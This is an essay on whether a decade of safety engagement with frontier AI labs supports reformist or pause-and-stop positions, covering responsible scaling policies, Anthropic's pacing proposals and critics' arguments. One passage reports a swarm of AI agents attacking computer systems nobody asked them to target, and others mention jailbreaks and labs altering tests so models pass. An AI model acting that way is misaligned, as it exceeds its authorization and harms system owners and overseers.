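# The record of safety engagement with frontier AI labs as evidence for or against abolitionism

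## What reformers and abolitionists disagree about

Frontier labs are companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since the mid-2010s, people who think such models could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction, have put a great deal of effort into working with these companies. They have founded and funded labs, worked for them, helped write their safety policies, tested their models and negotiated with them over promises. This is reformist engagement, the attempt to make frontier labs safer by working with them while they continue to build models.

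Abolitionists think safety engagement with frontier AI labs was a mistake, or at best a distraction. They believe the world should stop frontier AI development rather than make it safer while it continues. They predicted that commercial pressure would co-opt reform, and roughly a decade of corporate behavior is now available to test that prediction.

### What each camp wants done

Abolitionist demands are more conditional than the name implies. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, proposed a halt to training any system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, until people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. The frontier labs passed that threshold long ago. The group thought individual countries, especially the United States, could start at once. But it did not expect any country or company to give up its competitive position for long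 unless the others did the same, so it wants a global pause.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organizations working on AI risk, changed its strategy in 2023 to seek an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Its staff drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), under which governments would stop dangerous advances in capability but leave today's AI applications in use.

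These abolitionists want development to stop first, with the burden of proof on whoever wants to restart it. They do not want to get rid of chatbots or rule out smarter-than-human AI forever. The label recalls the campaign against the slave trade, a comparison that Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, drew in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. Miller pointed out that campaigners ended slavery even though it was deeply embedded in the British economy and extremely costly to end.

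The fullest recent statement of the reformist position is *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026). He argues that the probability of disaster from AI depends on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. If a good number of actors can build powerful AI anyway, a careful company near the front can lower the risk for everyone by publishing safeguards that others copy and by making good practice something rivals must match to win staff and customers. Amodei calls this a race to the top. He considers stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible.

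Felix de Simone, an organizer at PauseAI US, objects to sorting the companies into good guys and bad guys. He told Transformer that some people in AI safety still do this, but that all of the companies are in the same race to the bottom.

Amodei now wants to slow down, which is new. In September, he proposed "pacing" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). Labs would continue training but take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thinks a pause made little sense when people first proposed it in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He writes that researchers can learn a great deal about those dangers from today's models, and that even an extra year or two before the critical level of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The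 November essay added an outline for legislation, with mandatory testing and speed limits on the use of AI to build better AI.

Some people hold positions between the two camps. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives the view of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group favors pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would have American development resume only if the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

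Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long safety work would take, and neither bases his estimate on anything like a measurement. Amodei thinks a year or two, well used, could do a lot. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and that a purely domestic slowdown therefore cannot be enough.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström wants the labs to stop rather than slow down. He compares them to a driver in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon who is doing 90 kilometers an hour and offers to slow to 50. "You need to stop the car!" In the November essay, Anthropic undertook to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. Häggström (2026) responded in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have written 85 instead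 of 50. The comparison expresses the abolitionist complaint well, but it leaves out competitors, who are a large part of Amodei's case.

### The forms engagement has taken

Founding a lab is the most drastic form of engagement. Worries about safety played a part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and backers who shared those worries provided some of the early funding.

Many more people have taken jobs at the labs. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, published guidance on doing so in June 2023 and rewrote it in May 2024, because events in between had made its staff more concerned about working for these companies. Their overall view in *Should you work at a frontier AI company* (2024) was that "it's complicated", and that such a job is a good idea for some people in some roles at some companies and a bad idea for others.

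Other engagement comes from people the labs don't employ. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, advised Anthropic on its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The RSP was an early safety framework, a lab's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to tests and safeguards. METR and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute also do pre-deployment testing, in which they examine some models before public release. Since the autumn of 2026, Anthropic has also hosted embedded evaluators, outside assessors with nearly as much access as an employee. Governments have also negotiated voluntary commitments with the labs, which are public promises that no law enforces. The White House announced the best-known set in July 2023.

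Transformer groups much of this under the name "inside game", along with jobs in government and at think tanks. That grouping is a little too wide for judging reformist engagement, because someone who drafts a statute in a ministry is not working with a lab, and abolitionists lobby governments too. MIRI's draft agreement, for example, is addressed only to governments. A new AI law is therefore not automatically evidence for the reformers' position.

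Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015, and it added a profit-making arm in 2019. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The main events of 2023 were an open letter for a six-month pause (March), a joint statement on extinction risk (May), the White House commitments (July), Anthropic's RSP (September), President Biden's executive order on AI (October), and the first international AI safety summit and the OpenAI board's brief removal of Altman (both November). In 2024, companies made further promises at a summit in Seoul, the European Union adopted its AI Act, and California's governor vetoed a safety bill, SB 1047. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. California enacted a lighter law, SB 53, that September, and a public call to prohibit superintelligence followed in October.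 Amodei publicly supported pacing in September 2026, and on November 30 he disclosed that Anthropic had delayed a training run, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

### Two statements and two camps

In 2023 reformers and abolitionists could still sign the same statement, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023), more than 350 scientists, researchers and executives signed it, including Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Signing didn't commit anyone to stop doing anything, so people building the technology could sign it alongside people who wanted it halted.

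The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025, left no such room. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done "safely and controllably", and strong public buy-in. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the most prominent scientists in the field, signed both documents. None of the chief executives of the American frontier labs signed the later one, although Max Tegmark, the institute's president, says he personally offered each of them the chance.

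In 2025 Tegmark wrote that people who think of themselves as the AI safety community had increasingly split into two camps over whether to race to superintelligence. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members believe superintelligence is inevitable, because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, so their own company or country had better build it first. Camp B opposes racing because it believes the result would be uncontrollable, take power away from people, or kill them. Tegmark thought the split also predicted policy views, with Camp A leaning toward self-regulation and voluntary commitments, and Camp B toward binding standards like those drug companies must meet before selling a medicine.

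Tegmark's division is useful, but he leads one side's campaign, and few in Camp A would accept his name for it. Amodei expressly denies that a "race to the top" means hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. The division's link to policy has also weakened since Tegmark wrote, because the head of a frontier lab is now proposing binding legislation that includes speed limits. Lifland fits neither camp, because he wants an immediate pause but would, as a last resort, race as slowly as possible.

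Signatures are also an imprecise measure of people's views. Tegmark reported that someone at a leading company would have signed in 2025 but feared the professional consequences, and he warned against guessing a person's camp from who pays their salary. It is also somewhat unclear what the signers want to prohibit. The statement's introduction describes systems that significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. The institute's own press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses "most" cognitive tasks, a threshold that developers would cross much sooner. Tegmark answers that lawyers can settle definitions once the political will exists. Russell, quoted in the same release, says the proposal is not a ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. If Russell is right,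 the disagreement with reformers is over who must prove safety, and whether they must prove it before building or while building.

### The prediction, and three questions about it

Abolitionists' absorption prediction is that a frontier lab will adopt a safety reform while the reform is cheap and doesn't slow the lab down, but will drop it or keep it in name only once that changes.

A lab would contradict the prediction by refusing even cheap reforms or by keeping an expensive one. A long list of adopted reforms is therefore not evidence either way until someone works out what each one cost.

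People can accept the prediction, or most of it, without being abolitionists. *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance* (2024) argues that the need for profit increasingly makes the labs' corporate structures, safety frameworks and policy work ineffective. Yet it ends by recommending ordinary legislation, and it makes an exception for technical safety research inside the labs, on the ground that companies want safe products too. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* makes no such exception. It argues that looking serious about safety helps a lab recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and sell to consumers, so even honest research inside the lab does damage. Evidence that a lab abandoned a promise bears much more directly on the first argument than on the second.

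Arguments about the record also tend to conflate three questions: whether the promised reforms happened, whether engagement caused those that did, and whether a campaign for a halt would have done better. The answers can favor different sides. Someone might conclude that the labs broke most of their promises but engagement was still the best available option, or that they kept most of them but a campaign for a halt would have achieved more.

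Whether Anthropic's recent slowing counts as a success for reform depends partly on whether the company really delayed its training run and observes its 14-day wait, and partly on whether delays of that size make anyone safer. Häggström's complaint is only about the second question. He thinks Anthropic's commitments are worth very little, but he does not accuse the company of breaking them.

Even if the delays do help, it is unclear whether a decade of engagement produced them. Amodei names two things that changed his mind in 2026: the speed at which AI had begun to help build its successors, and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Neither came from safety advocates inside the labs. A reformer would say that it still took a chief executive with a long-standing concern about risk to respond by slowing down, and that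 may be right. Testing this requires an estimate of counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the engagement. Amodei accepts that standard, describing Anthropic's purpose as lowering the overall risk compared with a world in which the company did not exist. This is a much harder test than keeping promises, because a world without Anthropic would also lack one of the fastest competitors in the AI race.

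Comparing safety engagement with a campaign for a halt is even harder, because nobody has run such a campaign on a similar scale. The open letter of March 2023 asked for a six-month pause, and Silicon Valley ignored it, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025). But one letter is weak evidence of what a larger campaign could achieve. The fair comparison is with what the same people could have achieved if they had spent the same money and ten years of their careers on stopping the labs.

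## The abolitionist case that commercial pressure absorbs reform

The absorption prediction depends on claims about how companies behave under competition and how people behave when they work for those companies or want to stay on good terms with them. Its best-known proponent is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) explains the change. Yudkowsky responded that, as far as he could recall, when AI companies promise to do something safe and expensive later, they always renege "as soon as the bill comes due".

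Yudkowsky allowed one exception, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Demis Hassabis turned down higher offers for DeepMind and sold it to Google, which had agreed to an ethics board. By Yudkowsky's account, Hassabis kept his word, but the reform still failed because Google broke its promises about the board.

Some of the people who have done most to develop the argument are not straightforward abolitionists. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thinks Anthropic should stop scaling up its models and campaign for a pause, but he also thinks the company was right to abandon its old policy, which he calls unworkable. Richard Ngo, a former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, has serious doubts about the pause movement.

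### Competition and revisable promises

A lab that pauses alone loses customers, investors and staff to rivals that carry on. Leaders who think they are more careful than those rivals also lose the influence that was their reason for building AI. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, defended the 2026 change on these grounds. He thought unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that a lab that stopped would probably lose its relevance.

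Abolitionists agree with Kaplan about the incentives. The journalist Garrison Lovely, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, argues that once a company decides the race is better with it taking part, it can never decide not to race. The argument for starting a careful lab is an equally good argument against stopping later, whenever stopping would be expensive.

Competition probably doesn't rule out all restraint, because a lab with a lead can slow down a little without losing its place. Anthropic's recent training delay may be an example. Competition gives a lab reason to avoid only the kinds of restraint that would make it lose its place.

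Habryka thinks a company has not committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. He imagines telling a worried LessWrong user that the site's privacy policy clearly rules out sending private messages to third parties, then a week later using a sub-clause to change the policy and sending the messages out. He would have followed the policy throughout, but the user would have every right to be furious.

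Mowshowitz points out that a voluntary commitment binds a company only because people get angry when the company breaks it. In his reading, Anthropic's defenders treat that anger as another reason not to make hard commitments. Without such commitments, critics would have nothing to enforce.

In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (Habryka and Greenblatt, 2023), a dialogue published soon after Anthropic's first RSP, Habryka described a related problem. If the public treats every description of what a lab expects to do as a binding commitment, the lab's leaders have good reason to leave out anything specific. He thought this was why Anthropic had put off the most important decisions in its policy, leaving what he called an IOU.

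A lab can also avoid a commitment by leaving its wording alone and changing the test that triggers it. A commenter on *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* assumed that if an RSP got in the way of a release, the lab would quickly revise either the policy or the tests that trigger it. A change to the tests would be much harder for outsiders to spot.

The people who designed RSPs can fairly reply that they never relied on voluntary promises alone. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) described the policies as a first step and predicted that voluntary commitments would be insufficient. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea and now works at Anthropic, says a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He hoped company policies would become a floor for regulation.

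But Anthropic's staff often described the policy in stronger terms. Habryka says employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to the mast. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, acknowledged that the company's early text and many employees' statements made the commitments look much more ironclad than they turned out to be. He called this "pretty poor judgement" and admitted he had shared in it.

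### Pay, loyalty and reputation

Habryka notes that the senior employees who vouched for the RSP are now worth at least tens of millions of dollars. Karnofsky disclosed in 2023 that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Whether a lab does more good than harm depends on many uncertain guesses, and a financial stake can make people find the favorable guesses more convincing without noticing.

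Loyalty and the hope of influence can also keep employees at a lab. Habryka and Greenblatt discussed the risk that employees would stay when they ought to leave, because quitting would end their influence and someone had promised that things would improve. They agreed that lab staff should write down in advance the conditions under which they would "loudly quit".

This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly anecdote and introspection. People who think a lab is good for the world are more likely to join it, so its staff would probably defend it even if money and loyalty had no effect on them. Data on how individual employees' views changed after they joined, or after their shares rose in value, would be more informative.

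Safety staff and safety policies also improve a lab's reputation, which helps it recruit. *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* compares Anthropic's appeal to safety-minded people with the way OpenAI's nonprofit structure once attracted talent. Samin says dozens of people who work on making Anthropic's models more capable would refuse to do the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, though the number is his own impression. If he is right, Anthropic's reputation has added to the workforce building frontier AI.

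Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, put such charges to Thomas after the 2026 change. Ó hÉigeartaigh said Anthropic and its staff had used the RSP to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider tougher rules. Thomas thought the first had probably happened and agreed that the RSP had played some part in recruitment, though a smaller one than talk of not pushing the frontier. Thomas disputed the third charge, arguing that the policies were meant to make regulation more likely by showing that voluntary commitments worked.

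Activists call the general practice "safetywashing". Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that climate campaigners had learned from dealing with oil companies like Exxon not to trust industry or let it set the narrative. The policy researcher Akash Wasil made a similar objection during the early debate over RSPs, which seemed to him to be a catchy name for asking the public to let the labs keep scaling and trust them to work out the dangers over time.

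### Ngo's account of "pragmatic alignment"

Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, tries to explain why the people best placed to object mostly didn't. He argues that over the past decade alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, became so entangled with making AI more capable that the distinction between the two lost most of its meaning.

Ngo calls the culture behind this "pragmatic alignment". He thinks the damage came from two habits combined. Its members justified their work by its expected effect on how advanced AI would turn out, and they almost never called out people who misused that kind of argument.

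Arguments about consequences are easy to bend, because a researcher can nearly always find a possible future in which the project they already want to do helps. Ngo's main example is the "overhang", a stock of unused computing power or untried ideas that could allow a sudden jump in AI capability. Some people in the field argued that faster progress now would use up the overhang and make later progress more gradual. Ngo says they applied this argument to whatever they wanted to speed up, and assumed that something else would limit the overall pace.

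Ngo remembers Sam Altman arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress on algorithms would reduce a computing overhang. He later heard that Altman was planning to raise enormous sums for chip factories, which would greatly increase the supply of computing power. Ngo concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives, and that he himself had been "flinching away" from that possibility.

Ngo thinks a healthier community would have caught such arguments. He describes an "extreme fear of publicly criticizing powerful people" in the community and a habit of assuming that others were honestly mistaken. While preparing his essay, he reread an old post about the community's reluctance to challenge AI companies and found that he had strongly downvoted it. He thinks he did so because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI.

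Ngo also criticizes Paul Christiano, an influential alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI. Ngo could find no public criticism of the company from Christiano's time there, although he understands that Christiano opposed some of its strategy internally. Ngo thinks that because the field respected Christiano's judgment, his presence and public silence counted as evidence for OpenAI's plans, despite his private objections.

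In the 2023 dialogue with Greenblatt, Habryka said that most people in AI safety already worked for AI companies. He feared that within a few years so many careers would depend on getting along with the labs that the field could no longer withdraw its endorsement. That has not fully happened. Habryka and Ngo both criticize the labs by name, and Anthropic's change of policy drew angry responses from much of the community. The record better supports the more modest claim that criticism came late and that critics lost something by speaking out.

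Ngo is a good witness to his own motives, and he admits that prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. His evidence about other people's motives is weaker, because he often treats the convenience of their arguments as a sign that they were rationalizing, and a sincere researcher could have made the same arguments.

Ngo also limits his conclusions. He says he is not confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world. He considers alignment researchers more earnest than any other community of their size, and says he holds them to account for that reason. He is more excited about the movement to pause or stop AI than about the rest of the field, mainly because its members have the courage to criticize the labs. But he doesn't trust it to recognize which strategies could end in a dictatorial concentration of power.

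### How much of this requires bad faith

Very little of the abolitionist case depends on people being dishonest. Competition puts pressure on honest managers too, and those who sincerely believe their lab is the careful one have an extra reason to stay ahead. Honest managers also revise policies when they decide they made a mistake, which is how Karnofsky describes the 2026 change. Pay and loyalty influence people most when they don't notice the influence. Critics can keep quiet out of fear or kindness without meaning to mislead anyone. An honest, respected safety researcher probably does more for a lab's reputation than a cynical one would.

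A lab acts in bad faith when it makes a promise it expects to break, or redesigns a test so that its model will pass. Some critics think Anthropic did something close to the first. Mowshowitz argues that the company benefited enormously from senior employees' belief that the RSP was binding, and that outsiders shouldn't treat this as an accident. Habryka doubts that anyone deceived those employees, because they drafted the policy themselves.

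Rob Bensinger, a longtime MIRI staff member, suggests an explanation between deceit and honest error. He now thinks he would have predicted the labs' behavior better by assuming that many people in them were prone to talk themselves into breaking promises for the greater good, like the circle around Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX. Thomas says there was no secret internal version of the RSP, only an ambiguous document that people read differently. Wasil was not convinced that the RSP's supporters had set out to weaken the policy debate.

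If well-meaning companies absorb reform too, evidence that Amodei is sincere does not refute the abolitionist case. But the good-faith version of the argument also gives less support to abolitionism in particular, because a law that bound every lab would remove much of the penalty for restraint and take the power to rewrite the rules away from the companies. Abolitionists who conclude that development must stop because labs absorb voluntary reforms also have to argue that the labs would weaken or capture such a law, or that no law short of a halt would be enough.

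### Where the people and money went

Habryka also thinks engagement took up most of the resources that people worried about AI could have used to slow its development. This objection would hold even if engagement had corrupted nobody.

In his account, the field faced a choice around 2023. Some people, including him, wanted to tell policymakers that progress was already too fast and to press for rules that would restrain companies immediately, such as limits on the computing power used in training. Others preferred "if-then" commitments, under which companies or governments would agree to slow down if tests showed that a model was dangerous. These were attractive because people could support them without yet believing in the danger.

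Habryka estimates that the second plan redirected around 60% of the field's talent and funding. METR and another evaluation group, Apollo Research, were to develop the tests, while people inside companies and governments worked on the commitments. He now considers the effort a huge waste, because it produced no clear tests of danger and no one willing to be bound by them. He wishes the people involved had explained the risk of extinction directly to policymakers and promoted measures like legal liability for AI harms or a moratorium on new data centers. He does not claim that a sudden pause was achievable in 2023.

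METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, replied that her organization had not taken much of the field's experienced technical talent. She thought only two or three of its current employees had worked full-time on technical AI safety before joining. Another participant in the thread, who shared Habryka's view, listed 14 staff members who had been around the field for years. Barnes answered that most of them had never held a full-time technical safety job, and that METR had hired some straight from their studies. For contrast, she named 30 people at Anthropic with such experience.

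Barnes and her critics were partly counting different things. Habryka values people who can communicate, organize and start projects more than he values technical researchers, and he thinks METR and Apollo attracted more people than any employer except the labs. But Barnes's comparison gives little support to engagement as a whole, because if she is right, the experienced researchers went to a frontier lab, which abolitionists would consider worse.

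Karnofsky objected to the estimate itself, saying that testing had attracted more resources than if-then commitments at almost every point, that testing was useful without such commitments, and that most AI safety researchers worked on neither. Habryka had supported his own view by saying that nearly half of all safety talent worked at Anthropic and that the RSP had guided most safety work there. When Karnofsky disputed this, Habryka cut his estimate of the RSP's share of the work at Anthropic to 15–20%.

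That revision makes the 60% hard to defend as a share of all safety talent. If half the field is at Anthropic and at most a fifth of its work was for the RSP, that work accounts for at most about 10% of the field's effort. To reach 60%, nearly everyone outside the company would have had to work on if-then commitments. The estimate could still be roughly right for funding or for people outside the labs, but nobody in the exchange gave figures for either.

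Karnofsky agreed that there had been far less appetite for slowing AI than he had hoped, but thought this counted even more heavily against campaigns for an immediate pause. Habryka answered that his own comparison was between if-then commitments and direct regulation, which he thinks has made more progress.

Some defenders of RSPs have since made concessions. In 2023, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger scolded a critic for missing the policy's "very clear" conditions for a pause. He now says people should put less weight on the theory behind RSPs because it always depended on turning the policies into regulation, which he now considers extremely unlikely.

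Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research and the more hopeful participant in the 2023 dialogue, made the plainest concession. In the dialogue, he gave Anthropic about a 60% chance of filling in the missing standards for its more dangerous future models within two years, provided its models didn't reach that level of danger first. Habryka roughly agreed with the number but was much more worried about the other 40%, in which the RSP would have persuaded people to stop criticizing Anthropic and then come to nothing. In 2026 Greenblatt wrote that Habryka's view of RSPs had "aged better than mine" and that he planned to explain how he had been wrong, though he still disagreed with significant parts of Habryka's broader argument.

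## The reformist case that safety-minded companies raise industry standards

Greenblatt's concession covers only RSPs, and the reformist case is broader. Amodei and Karnofsky, both at Anthropic, have set it out in the most detail. Amodei relies mainly on competition for staff and customers, while Karnofsky relies on companies trying out safety practices in public so that other companies and lawmakers can adopt the ones that work.

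### How the race to the top works

Amodei writes in his November essay that a careful lab can publish safety techniques for rivals to copy, and can help society oversee the whole industry by publishing detailed analyses of risk. But he writes most about the competition for staff, in which he takes part himself.

Many recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice. When they accept an offer, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. After a few recruits have done this, he says, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in that practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

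This works even if the rival company's managers don't care about safety, as long as they notice that they keep losing good people for the same reason. Amodei compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because it happens piecemeal and mostly unannounced. He accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, but considers the race to the top a powerful way to counteract it.

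Recruits can only cite practices they know about, and a rival only has to do enough to stop losing recruits. Competition for recruits should therefore work well at spreading practices that are visible and fairly easy to adopt, such as publishing a risk report. It should work badly for a step like holding back a finished model, which could cost a rival far more than losing a few researchers would. Abolitionists would also expect the easy practices to spread.

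Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may cite a practice that had little to do with the decision, giving the rival a false impression of what researchers want. Mowshowitz thinks the effects are usually good anyway. But a rival that adopted a practice because of a false impression could drop it after learning the truth.

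Amodei calls the practice "X" in this account and doesn't name a rival that changed, so outsiders can't check his claim. Some critics partly believe him. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) calls the company's strategy deeply flawed but grants that Anthropic has probably made some competitors' safety practices better than they would otherwise have been.

### Leading and accelerating

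Amodei admits to "a real tension" in the strategy. The leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but being ahead also accelerates the field. He says Anthropic has spent six years trying to manage this tension and has made many mistakes.

It therefore matters how much the strategy depends on having a lead. In October, Amodei wrote on X that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" if the company is at the frontier. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reported him as saying that the strategy works only at the frontier. A footnote to the November essay rejects that reading and says a company that isn't leading can still race to the top, though less powerfully.

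Mowshowitz uses this admission against Amodei. He argues that Anthropic, by racing to build superintelligence so that it can lead a race to the top, draws its rivals into both races. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think moving rivals toward them is worth speeding up AI development, especially if a company could have some of that influence from second place. Amodei doesn't estimate how much influence Anthropic would lose by coming second, or how much that would slow the field.

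The two men also disagree about how hard the problem is. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to believe that competent, moderately cautious work can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. If that belief is right, making every lab more careful could prevent a disaster, but if safe superintelligence requires scientific advances that nobody has made, the labs could all match Anthropic's best practice and still fail.

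Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, describes how the tension affected decisions inside Anthropic. Zarkesh joined in October 2024, later led an internal research infrastructure team, and quit in the summer of 2026. Zarkesh thinks the staff's belief in the company made compromises on safety easier to justify, and was disturbed by how much it seemed to take before Anthropic would risk falling behind.

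According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do research on making AI more capable. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see pushing forward as desirable. Zarkesh still believes that Amodei cares immensely about the world, but left partly because it was no longer clear that the world was better off with Anthropic in it, which is the test Amodei sets for the company. This is one person's account, and Zarkesh's doubts hardened over hundreds of conversations after leaving, so it's hard to separate what Zarkesh saw at Anthropic from what Zarkesh heard from others later.

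### A company grading its own record

Amodei writes that Anthropic's track record "validates the overall strategy". For evidence, he links to his October post replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. The post lists nine decisions from the previous year that Amodei says were good for safety and expensive for Anthropic.

The delayed release of Mythos is probably the best of these examples. Anthropic had its first models of this class in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defense could use them. Amodei thinks the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He also cites Anthropic's work on SB 53 when AI regulation was very unpopular, and biological safeguards so strict that biologists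 joke about them and rivals mention them in sales pitches. Other examples include a clash with the US Department of War, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and a gift of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) presents this list alongside Calvin's nine criticisms, which include computing deals worth $500 billion, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, the weakened RSP, and a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei answered that some of these were ordinary business decisions from before his call for pacing, and that the RSP had needed more flexibility. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled three of the nine better, including the bill, but he thinks his own list far outweighs Calvin's.

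But Amodei chose the items on his list and decided how much weight to give each. Mowshowitz agrees that they came at substantial cost and doesn't think any was a nefarious scheme, but he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic's decision in several cases, in ways the public can't easily see. If so, outsiders can't tell from the list how much the company gave up by choice. A large sacrifice can also do little for safety. Lifland reports that in his group's model, Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days.

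The list is better evidence that Anthropic is willing to make sacrifices for safety than that there is a race to the top. If Amodei's account of Mythos is right, the company gave up something valuable, and the absorption prediction has a counterexample. But the race to the top is a claim about what other companies do next, and the list is mostly about what Anthropic did. SB 53 does bind Anthropic's rivals, but through law rather than Anthropic's example. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has moved the other way on another of the nine items, support for limits on exports of advanced technology to China.

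### The founders' stake

Anthropic's seven co-founders, who say the world needs a careful company at the frontier, own a large part of Anthropic. The company's filing for a stock market listing, which became public in October, showed that each held about 240 million shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, valued each stake at the price from the latest private funding round.

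Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but the filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, according to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). If the pledges were worth nearly $80 billion, founders who kept them would still have nearly $3 billion each. They would also keep most of their power, because the planned structure gives them 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and a founder could give away 98% of his or her shares and still help decide how to cast those votes. A separate trust would have the authority to appoint a majority of the board.

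In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and points out that Amodei's company is currently winning that race. In a newsletter published the same day, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf adds that Amodei is very concerned about this, but not enough to delay his company's stock market listing.

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) asks whether it is moral to build something that threatens everyone's life because you think you can do it more safely than the competition, and whether being paid billions changes the answer. He says he isn't sure, but he is confident that anyone who takes on that job has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

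Who owns Anthropic's shares doesn't affect whether recruits influence rival labs. Amodei's financial stake matters more where readers have to trust his judgment, as when he says the record validates the strategy. Giving the money away wouldn't entirely remove the bias Zarkesh describes, because that bias comes from believing in the mission.

A public company must also persuade investors that it will make money. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic plays down in the filing both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will host embedded evaluators on its own, but that the rest of its pacing plan must apply across the industry. On that reading, the race to the top looks like a weaker reason for expensive restraint, because a company that waits for everyone else isn't setting an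 example.

### Karnofsky's case for first drafts

Karnofsky thinks of the early safety frameworks as first drafts. In 2023 he had three main hopes for them: that labs would work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a published safety target, that governments would find it easier to require practices labs had already tried, and that the policies would help people agree on which dangers to test for and what to do about them. None of these hopes required the labs' promises to be unbreakable. He also thought voluntary policies might be the best anyone could get if politicians never became worried enough to regulate.

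Karnofsky's best example is Anthropic's work against jailbreaks, tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) called for strong protection against the use of jailbreaks to get help with chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky says this pressure was a large part of why researchers prioritized a new kind of filter, and that it got busy teams across the company to cooperate. He believes Anthropic would not have achieved the same protection without something very like the RSP, though he is unsure the result justified all the effort.

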